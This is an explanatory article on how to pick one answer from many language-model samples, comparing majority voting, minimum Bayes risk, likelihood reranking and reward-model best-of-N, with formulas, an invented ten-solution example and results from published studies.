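# Why choosing the most typical output can beat choosing the highest-scored one

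## Ways to choose one answer from many samples

A large language model is a program that writes a continuation of a given text, called the prompt. A model asked the same question twenty times will usually write twenty different texts, some right and some wrong. Anyone who needs a single answer then has to pick one of them.

There are two kinds of rules for choosing one output from many. One keeps the most typical output, such as the answer that came up most often or the text that most resembles the rest. The other keeps the output rated highest by a second model trained to judge quality. In a fair number of experiments the typical output has been the better one, even though people want quality and typicality is at best a rough sign of it. The explanation starts with where the twenty different texts come from.

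### Why the same question gets different answers

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, define a language model as a probability distribution over all strings of text. The model builds up the probability of a string from small pieces. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

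$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the length of the text. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next position, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Two runs differ because the random draws differ. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against concluding that the model reasoned differently the second time.

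A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draws are. Behind each token's probability lies a raw score, the logit $z_v$, and the software divides every logit by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at temperature 2, about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and every run gives the same text, while at any temperature above zero runs can differ. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature to 1.0 for programmers who use their models, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its web chat.

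A high probability means that a text is, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct", so a false sentence can have a high probability if it reads like a plausible continuation. Later training that rewards correct or well-liked answers makes those answers more likely, but a sample from the resulting distribution can still be wrong.

Call the $N$ outputs for one prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the candidate pool, and any rule that picks one of them a selector.

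### The selectors

**Majority vote** counts final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it under the name self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The software then cuts the final answer $a_i$ out of each output, sets the reasoning aside, and returns the answer with the most copies:

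$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 when $a_i$ and $a$ match and 0 when they don't. Majority voting requires only a plurality, so four votes out of ten win if no other answer gets more than three.

Voting requires final answers that a program can compare. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) criticizes voting for counting differently worded versions of the same answer separately, so that "one half" and "0.5" would split their votes. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) leaves outputs with no readable answer out of the vote and breaks ties at random, so a pool of two readable answers does no better on average than a single sample.

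**Minimum Bayes risk**, or MBR, is for cases where counting breaks down. Two translations of a paragraph will hardly ever match word for word, so every candidate would get one vote. MBR replaces the yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity $u$ and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the samples:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} u(y_i, y')$$

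Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding takes its name from statistics, where risk means expected loss. It chooses the text with the smallest expected mismatch to the other texts the model might have written. Averaging over every possible text is infeasible, so MBR estimates the average from the samples, as Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *It's MBR All the Way Down*. If the similarity measure $u$ is 1 for equal final answers and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes majority vote. MBR inherits the biases of its similarity measure. It also needs many comparisons, since 100 samples form 4,950 pairs.

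**Likelihood reranking** uses the model's own probabilities a second time, now to rank finished texts. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, called it sample-and-rank: they drew 20 replies at temperature 0.88 and kept the most probable one. Because products of many small numbers are awkward, software works with logarithms:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \log p(y_i \mid x) = \arg\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log p(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x)$$

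Every extra token adds another negative term to the total log-probability, so the total favours short texts. A common variant divides by the length $|y_i|$ to compare the average per token. This removes the automatic advantage of short texts, but it can favour long, repetitive ones whose tokens are easy to predict. Both versions need the token probabilities, so they can't be used with a service that returns only text.

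**Best-of-N** brings in the second model. A reward model $r$ takes a prompt and an output and gives a number, and the selector returns the output with the largest number:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; r(x, y_i)$$

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that the score used in best-of-N may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, correctness, and that a higher score means a better output relative to others for the same prompt. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) points out that best-of-N needs only text from the generator, so it can work with a model that outsiders reach only through a paid interface. It also needs a trained scorer, built from human ratings or from solutions marked right and wrong.

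Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish two meanings of $r$: the true reward $r^*$, such as whether a proof is valid or whether people find a reply helpful, and the reward model's imperfect estimate of it, $\hat{r}$. Best-of-N maximises $\hat{r}$, but the user cares about $r^*$. Optimising $\hat{r}$ more strongly can lower $r^*$, an effect called over-optimisation.

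Some authors use "best-of-N" for any rule that picks one output from $N$, including voting, and others use it when the score is the model's own confidence, with no trained scorer. Here it means selection by a reward model unless otherwise noted.

**The oracle selector** is imaginary. It returns a right output whenever the pool contains one, and so marks the ceiling for every real rule. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the success of repeated sampling into two parts: coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right, and precision, the ability to pick that sample out. An oracle has perfect precision, so its success rate equals coverage. For one problem, if each sample is right with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ samples include a right one is

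$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In practice $p$ is unknown, so researchers draw $n > k$ samples and count the $c$ correct ones. They then compute the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct sample, $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. The average of this share over a set of problems estimates coverage.

The gap between the oracle and real selectors can be large. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of hard questions that require long web searches, drew 16 samples per question from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A single sample was right 9.3% of the time, and the pool contained a right answer for 38.3% of questions. The best of the three selectors, which used the model's own confidence score, reached 24.6%. It beat plain voting, so choosing the most typical answer does not always win. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found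 that every method of choosing one attempt scored below the oracle on general agent tasks, which take many steps and use tools.

Some tasks have a checker, a procedure that determines correctness without error for its purpose, which can serve as a real oracle. A proof checker such as Lean, for example, can go through ten thousand attempted proofs and keep the valid one. The choice between the most typical output and the highest-scored one matters when no such checker exists.

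Theorists use "coverage" in a related sense, for how much probability the model gives to good answers. Huang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient that gets larger as coverage gets worse. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that when there is a single right answer $y^*$, this coefficient equals $1 / p(y^* \mid x)$. If the model gives that answer a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is 1,000, which is also the average number of samples needed to get the answer once.

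### Three meanings of "typical"

Majority vote, MBR and likelihood reranking all have some claim to choosing the typical output, but they don't mean the same thing by it.

For majority vote, typical means the most frequent final answer. With enough samples the winner is the mode of the distribution of answers, that is, the single most probable answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the texts that end in it:

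$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{ans}(y) = a} p(y \mid x)$$

An answer can therefore win even if each text leading to it is improbable, as long as there are many such texts. In MBR, the most typical sample is the one most similar to the others in the pool, so the choice depends on the similarity measure. A summary can be typical in this sense even if no other sample matches it exactly. Likelihood reranking picks the most probable text in the pool. With a large enough pool, that text is the mode of the distribution over whole texts.

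This last meaning can mislead, as Meister and colleagues illustrate with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability $0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40}$, about $5.9 \times 10^{-30}$, roughly 11 million times smaller. But there is only one all-heads sequence, and there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with exactly 60 heads. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, and getting 100 heads practically never happens.

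Information theory has an exact notion for this. The entropy rate $H$ of a process is the average surprise per symbol, where the surprise of a symbol is minus the logarithm of its probability. A sequence $y$ of length $n$ belongs to the typical set if its own average surprise is close to $H$:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n} \log p(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

For long sequences from a well-behaved process, the typical set holds nearly all the probability. The all-heads sequence is outside it because it is too probable, with an average probability per flip of 0.6, compared with about 0.51 for a typical run. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) calls such sequences "over-typical", although they almost never occur.

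*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) makes the same argument with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, and concludes that a language model's samples come overwhelmingly from the typical set and are hardly ever the single most probable text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes an exception for distributions with extremely low entropy, where one text has most of the probability and so most samples are the mode.

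Likelihood reranking doesn't find the mode of whole texts when the pool is small. From ten runs of the 60% coin, it would pick the one with the most heads, probably around 67. The larger the pool, the further above 60 that number tends to be.

### Ten solutions to one problem

The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both, so the right answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The pool below is invented, with figures chosen to make the rules conflict. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable text.

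| Solution | Final sum | Answer | Tokens | Log-probability | Per token | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 + 20 − 6 | 47 | 40 | −18.0 | −0.45 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 33 + 14 | 47 | 36 | −19.8 | −0.55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 20 + 27 | 47 | 38 | −22.8 | −0.60 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 27 + 14 + 6 | 47 | 50 | −25.0 | −0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 33 + 20 | 53 | 20 | −10.0 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 33 + 20 | 53 | 24 | −13.2 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
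| 7 | 33 + 20 | 53 | 30 | −13.5 | −0.45 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 27 + 14 | 41 | 12 | −8.4 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 33 + 20 − 7 | 46 | 45 | −18.0 | −0.40 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 33 + 20 − 5 | 48 | 140 | −28.0 | −0.20 | 0.64 |

Majority vote returns 47, which has four votes against three for 53. The four solutions reach 47 in different ways. Solution 2, for instance, adds the 33 multiples of 3 and the 14 multiples of 5 that aren't also multiples of 3.

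For MBR, let the similarity of two solutions be the fraction of their distinct numbers, including the final answer, that appear in both. Solutions 1 and 5 contain five distinct numbers between them and share two, 33 and 20, so their similarity is 2/5. Solutions 5, 6 and 7 are the most central, with an average similarity of 0.40 to the other nine, and solution 1 comes next with 0.33. MBR therefore returns 53. Solutions 5, 6 and 7 make the same mistake in the same way, so they resemble each other more than the four correct solutions, which took separate paths. If similarity depended only on the final answer, MBR would have returned 47.

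Likelihood reranking by total log-probability picks solution 8, which has the highest total in the pool at −8.4. It is the shortest solution, and it doesn't account for the six numbers that are multiples of both. Its probability is still only about one in 4,400, which is why it appears just once in the pool. Reranking by average log-probability per token instead picks solution 10, because it writes out the multiples in long lists, where each token is easy to predict from the last. That solution miscounts the overlap and gets 48.

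Best-of-N picks solution 9. Its working is tidy and its method is right, including the correction for numbers counted twice, but it subtracts 7 instead of 6. The answer is 46.

An oracle would return any of the first four solutions, which are the correct ones. Coverage is high, since five in six of the possible sets of three solutions from these ten include a correct one.

The reward scores in the table usually rank right solutions above wrong ones. If each of the four right solutions is paired with each of the six wrong ones, the right one has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs. All three solutions with the crude error, 53, score far below every correct one. Best-of-N still fails because it picks the single highest-scored solution, which is wrong here. The vote ignores the scores and picks the right answer.

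The table is a constructed example, and a small change to solution 9's score would reverse the result. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. So when a vote beats best-of-N, the scorer's errors must be the cause. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* that the better approach depends on how good the generator is relative to the reward model.

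Voting can beat a reward model, which is surprising because voting doesn't measure quality. A reward model is trained on many examples to recognize good answers, and it scores each candidate based on its full text. Voting only counts how often each answer appears, so ten copies of a wrong answer count as much as ten copies of the right one. Its only information comes from the same model that produced the errors.

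## Exam questions with one final answer: majority vote against reward models

Majority voting helps when a model's correct solutions give the same final answer more often than its incorrect ones do. Wang and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis when they introduced self-consistency in 2022. A problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty solutions tend to go wrong at different points and end in different numbers. If six of ten solutions are wrong but all six give different answers, the right answer wins with four votes, and each wrong answer gets only one.

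To test the method, they drew 40 outputs per question from each of four language models and compared the majority answer with the answer from a single output, generated by always taking the most probable next token. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The far smaller UL2 gained only about three points, from 4.1% to 7.3%. The best earlier result on GSM8K, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 paired with a second model of the same size, trained to check its solutions. PaLM with voting scored higher, but because the two results used different models to generate solutions, they are a poor test of voting against a trained checker.

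### Thirty comparisons on shared pools

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, gave both selectors the same candidate pools. They generated the candidates with three fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B (the last number is the parameter count in billions). The two reward models, ArmoRM with 8 billion parameters and GRM with 3 billion, were the best of their sizes for reasoning on RewardBench, a public ranking. The team took 500 questions from each of five question sets, drew 512 outputs per question at temperature 1, and split each question's outputs into four pools of 128. Combining the three generators, two reward models and five question sets gave 30 setups.

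On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the vote did better in five setups out of six (percentage of questions answered correctly):

| Generator | Majority vote | Best-of-N with ArmoRM | Best-of-N with GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.65 | 51.55 | 56.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.90 | 52.20 | 54.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.40 | 60.60 | 63.95 |

With Llama and ArmoRM, best-of-N was nine points behind a rule that ignores the scores. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the small gap for Gemma with ArmoRM could be due to chance.

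On the other four sets best-of-N was mostly ahead. The percentages below are averages over the six setups for each set.

| Question set | Form of answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Setups with best-of-N ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | free | 60.0 | 56.7 | 1 of 6 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | multiple choice | 59.5 | 62.4 | 5 of 6 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | multiple choice | 48.7 | 50.9 | 3 of 6 |
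| GSM8K | free | 83.0 | 84.4 | 5 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | multiple choice | 77.1 | 79.2 | 6 of 6 |

Best-of-N beat the vote in 20 of the 30 setups, though by less than a point in five of them. The vote won the other 10, half of them on MATH500. The widest gaps were with Gemma, where best-of-N using ArmoRM beat the vote by 13.2 points in chemistry and 10.5 in MMLU-Pro mathematics. On average, best-of-N led by about one point, but without Gemma the vote would have led by 0.6.

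The answer format may explain part of this pattern. When the answer is a free number or expression, wrong answers can be spread over many values, while multiple choice limits them to a few options, so more of them match. But format can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K also asks for a free number, and best-of-N won in five of six setups there.

When Rakhsha and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, best-of-N was ahead in 11 of 15 setups. On MATH500, majority voting still scored higher with both Llama (60.65% to 54.50%) and Qwen (66.40% to 63.35%).

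### How one high-scoring error decides the outcome

Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the highest-scored right output beats the highest-scored wrong one:

$$\max_{i \text{ right}} \hat{r}(x, y_i) \; > \; \max_{j \text{ wrong}} \hat{r}(x, y_j)$$

Best-of-N selects the output with the highest score and ignores the rest, which is why it failed on the multiples problem even though most of the scores there were in the right order. Majority vote counts every output in the pool, so no single output has much influence on the result.

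For this reason, whether best-of-N gets a question right often depends on which samples happen to be in the pool. On one question from MMLU-Pro mathematics, 30% of Qwen2.5-3B's samples were right. Choosing by ArmoRM's scores raised the success rate, but it stayed below 80% however large the pool. Among 500 questions from that set, Rakhsha and colleagues found about 175 on which best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

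A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, makes the comparison exact. Suppose each output is right with probability $p$. Its score is random noise, plus a bonus $d$ if the output is right. Let the noise follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. It has a convenient property: the highest of $n$ independent draws follows the same curve, moved up by $\ln n$. With $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong outputs in the pool, the best right score therefore centres on $d + \ln n_r$ and the best wrong score on $\ln n_w$. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows the logistic curve, which gives

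$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ is right}) = \frac{n_r e^d}{n_r e^d + n_w} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{p\,e^d}{p\,e^d + 1 - p}$$

as the pool grows and the shares of right and wrong outputs settle at $p$ and $1 - p$.

Suppose $p = 0.3$, seven wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, and the bonus is $d = 1$. The scorer then ranks a right output above a wrong one 73% of the time. A pool of 100 would have about 30 right and 70 wrong outputs. The best right score centres on $1 + \ln 30 \approx 4.4$ and the best wrong score on $\ln 70 \approx 4.2$. The wrong outputs have more chances to score high by chance, which nearly cancels the bonus. Best-of-N is right 54% of the time, and a larger pool does not change this.

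The vote does far better here, because the right answer has three times the share of any rival. A bound from *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows how quickly its advantage builds up. If the right answer has probability $p_1$ and each wrong answer $k$ has a smaller probability $p_k$, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

With the numbers above and 128 samples, the vote is right at least 99% of the time.

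Suppose the question is harder, with $p = 0.05$, one wrong answer at probability 0.4 and the other wrong answers scattered. Suppose the scorer is also better, with $d = 2$, so it ranks a right output above a wrong one 88% of the time. Best-of-N then succeeds in 28% of pools. The vote's chance of success falls towards zero as samples are added, and is at most 3.5% with only 20 samples, by the matching upper bound in the same paper.

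Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, in general, as the pool grows, the vote's accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions for which the right answer is the model's most probable answer. The better selector for a whole test therefore depends on the mix of questions. If a test contained only the two invented kinds of question, the vote would score higher once more than about 38% were of the first kind.

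Real questions divide in much the same way. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares majority vote with a trained scorer on GSM8K, separating the questions by whether most samples were right. When most were right, the vote was correct 99.7% of the time and the scorer 92.7%. When only a minority were right, the vote was correct 19.3% of the time, slightly worse than picking a sample at random. Across all questions, the scorer was ahead by about one percentage point.

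Real scores need not follow the Gumbel curve. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a version for other distributions, in which a constant $c$ takes the place of $e^d$. This constant is the fraction of right outputs that score above a threshold divided by the fraction of wrong outputs that do, in the limit as the threshold rises to the top of the scale. Because $c$ depends only on the extreme top of the scale, a reward model can become better at ranking ordinary pairs without becoming any better at best-of-N. Their proof and the Gumbel model both treat the scores as independent, which is optimistic if many wrong solutions share a feature that the reward model overrates.

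### Rules that use both the count and the scores

A weighted vote, or weighted best-of-N, combines the count with the scores. It groups the outputs by final answer, adds up the scores in each group, and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} \hat{r}(x, y_i)$$

In the invented pool of ten solutions to the multiples problem, the scores of the four solutions with the answer 47 sum to 3.01. The scores of the three with the answer 53 sum to 1.15. The top-scored solution is the only one with the answer 46, so the total for 46 is 0.88. The weighted vote therefore returns 47, which is correct.

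Weighting can also let a rare right answer win if its score bonus $d$ is large enough. If an output with score $s$ gets weight $e^s$ in the illustrative model, then in a very large pool the right outputs weigh about $e^d$ times as much as an equal number of wrong ones. On the hard question, the totals for the right answer and the popular wrong answer are proportional to $0.05\,e^d$ and 0.4. The right answer wins once $e^d$ exceeds $0.4 / 0.05 = 8$, so $d$ must be above about 2.08. At $d = 2$ it narrowly loses, 0.37 to 0.40.

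Wu and colleagues argue informally that weighting raises the highest accuracy the vote can reach, as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. In their experiments, the weighted vote consistently beat the plain one. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes two scorers that lost to the plain vote when used for best-of-N but beat it when their scores weighted the votes.

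A practical weakness of the weighted vote is that it depends on the numerical scale of the scores. With ArmoRM, it beat the plain vote in all 15 of Rakhsha and colleagues' setups, but with GRM it did so in only seven. On CommonsenseQA with Llama, the GRM-weighted vote got 36.35%, while the plain vote got 75.75% and best-of-N with the same scores got 78.05%. GRM's ranking of the outputs was evidently useful there, so the problem came from adding up the scores. Negative scores are a likely cause, because if typical outputs score below zero, every extra copy of an answer lowers its total.

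Rakhsha and colleagues' own method, Majority-of-the-Bests, uses only the order of the scores. It starts from the observation that best-of-N may be right only half the time on some question and still return the right answer more often than any other single answer. The method estimates how often best-of-N would return each answer, and then takes the most frequent one:

1. Generate $N$ outputs and score them.
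2. Draw $m$ outputs at random from this pool, putting each one back after drawing it.
3. Keep the final answer of the highest-scored output in the subset.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, for instance 10,000.
5. Return the answer that won the most subsets.

This requires no new text from the generator. It doesn't even require the random draws, because there is an exact formula. Sort the outputs from the lowest score to the highest. The output in position $k$ wins a subset when the subset includes it and nothing above it, which happens with probability

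$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

Adding up these probabilities for each final answer gives its share of the wins. With subsets of three drawn from the ten solutions to the multiples question, 47 wins 60.4% of subsets and the top-scored answer, 46, wins 27.1%. 53 and 48 each win about 6%.

The subsets have to be much smaller than the pool. With subsets of ten drawn from the same ten solutions, the top-scored output appears in 65% of them and wins each time, so the method would fail in the same way as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues either set the subset size $m$ to the square root of $N$, about 11 for a pool of 128, or choose it adaptively. The adaptive version tries progressively smaller subsets and picks the size where the estimated shares change least from one size to the next.

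On MATH500 the combined rules gave these percentages:

| Generator | Reward model | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests, $m = \sqrt{N}$ | Majority-of-the-Bests, adaptive $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 62.90 | 62.40 | 62.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ArmoRM | 53.85 | 57.05 | 56.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ArmoRM | 67.10 | 67.85 | 68.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRM | 63.55 | 64.00 | 64.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 56.15 | 58.10 | 57.45 |
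| Qwen2.5-3B | GRM | 67.45 | 69.45 | 69.95 |

Every figure in the table is higher than both the plain vote and best-of-N on the same pools. Adaptive Majority-of-the-Bests beat the plain vote in all 30 setups. It beat best-of-N in 23, tied in two, and lost in the other five by at most 0.9 points. The reward models' scores therefore contained information that the vote count lacked, but best-of-N uses it poorly because it relies on one extreme score.

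In the illustrative model, Majority-of-the-Bests has the same threshold as the weighted vote. On the easier question, best-of-N returns the right answer 54% of the time and each wrong answer about 7% of the time, so picking the most frequent winner is almost certain to give the right answer. On the harder one, best-of-N returns the right answer 28% of the time and the popular wrong answer 30% of the time, so Majority-of-the-Bests would almost always return the wrong answer, while best-of-N would still be right by luck in some pools.

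### Stronger scorers and reasoning models

These experiments may be weak evidence about reward models in general, because the generators have at most nine billion parameters and the reward models are general-purpose. A reward model built for mathematics should give high scores to fewer wrong answers.

Early evidence for that view comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained two scorers based on GPT-4. The outcome scorer learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right. The step-level scorer, often called a process reward model, learned from human labels on 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score, so one doubtful step can give an otherwise neat solution a low score.

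Best-of-N with the step-level scorer solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from the MATH set, well above the vote, and its lead grew as the pool of candidate solutions got larger. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than the vote. The team also weighted the vote by the step-level scores, but this did not noticeably improve the results, as one would expect if the scorer's first choice is already reliable.

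On recent exams that the model could not have seen in training, with 100 samples per problem, the results were:

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step-level scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

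The outcome scorer did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, which are final exams for advanced high-school courses. It did better overall only because of the AMC, a mathematics contest on which majority voting answered barely a third of the problems correctly.

How the team collected labels probably mattered as much as labelling individual steps. For most of the project, they showed labellers the wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highest, then retrained the scorer on the new labels, and repeated this for ten rounds. The scorer was therefore trained on the kind of wrong solutions that best-of-N tends to select, which are rare in the ordinary samples used to train other reward models.

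Newer reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, and votes over their outputs are harder to beat. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, drew pools of 32 outputs from one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on mathematics problems. The vote beat best-of-N on three of four question sets. On the 2024 AIME, an American invitational contest with 30 problems a year, the vote got 83.4% and best-of-N got 79.1%. Best-of-N led only on GPQA, a set of science questions, by 63.9% to 63.5%. A weighted vote beat both rules on all four sets, and scoring added only about 2% to the computation.

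That scorer was much smaller than the generator. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested larger scorers, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of the mathematics reward model AceMath. The scorers chose from pools of eight answers by Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length ("thinking" mode) or answer directly. On four contests in thinking mode, best-of-N with the 72-billion-parameter scorer lost to the vote in seven of eight comparisons. In non-thinking mode it won all four. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for the idea that trained scorers help more when the generator's outputs are weak or noisy.

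Weighting did not help in thinking mode either. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, the smallest model got 17.7% with the vote weighted by the 7-billion scorer, compared with 22.8% for a single sample. A scorer that only added noise to the vote would not normally make it less accurate than a single sample. Either the scorer tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones on those problems, or the scale of its scores made the sums misleading, as seems to have happened with GRM.

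A scorer's familiarity with the generator's writing may matter more than its size. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing math scorers on pools of 32 solutions from Qwen3-8B, across six contests. Six of the seven did worse than majority vote, which averaged 54.2%, and the seventh beat it by less than a point. With pools of 16, the vote beat all seven. The team then trained a scorer with only 0.6 billion parameters on Qwen3-8B's own solutions. Its input is the generator's internal activations at the end of each step, rather than the solution's text. Best-of-N with this scorer reached 58.8%.

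The 2025 AIME appears in all three studies. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

| Generator | Pool | Scorer | Vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | own, 1.5B | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% | Montgomery and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 8 | AceMath-72B | 78.7% | 69.6% | 66.0% | Zhao and colleagues |
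| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 8 | AceMath-72B | 45.9% | 40.4% | 38.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking | 8 | AceMath-72B | 15.4% | 18.6% | 18.8% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | AceMath-7B | 56.7% | 43.3% | not tested | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | TrajSelector, 0.6B | 56.7% | 60.0% | not tested | Yu and colleagues |

Scorers that reason before they judge come closer to matching the vote's accuracy. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several versions of a judge that can use tools with a vote over 16 samples from Qwen3-32B. On the 2024 AIME, the vote solved 26 of 30 problems and the judges solved 24 to 26. On the 2025 AIME, the vote solved 24 and the judges solved 22 to 25. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier that explains its ratings beat the vote when there were few samples and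 roughly matched it when there were many, while using fewer tokens. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, also found that the vote beat best-of-N on reasoning models, but the generator scored its own outputs, so this is weak evidence about trained reward models.

Work from late 2026 has not settled whether majority voting or reward models work better. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a plain vote over 25 samples averaged 55.5% on five question sets and a weighted vote 55.0%. Weighting raised the score by 1.5 points on olympiad mathematics but lowered it by 4.2 points on one of the other sets. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) replaces the count with a check of each distinct answer, so an answer with few votes can win if its reasoning is sound. As the title states, this beats voting if the verifier is stronger. Polling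 several different models is another way to improve on a single model's vote, and it can outperform step-level scorers, according to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026).

### What the scores measure

If high-scoring errors are the problem, what they have in common matters. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models for mathematics use the question at all. They had the reward models score the same solutions with the original question, with no question, and with a question that belonged to a different solution. Each time, best-of-N chose by the resulting scores. The figures are average accuracies over four sets of mathematics problems.

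| Generator | Scorer | Pool | One output, no selection | Original question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork step-level, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork step-level, 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama outcome, 8B | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama step-level, 8B | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

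Removing the question barely hurt the two Skywork scorers. For the Llama generator with the outcome scorer, selection added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so more than two thirds of the benefit came from the solution text alone. Removing solution steps changed the scores much more than removing the question did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and do less to verify that it answers the question.

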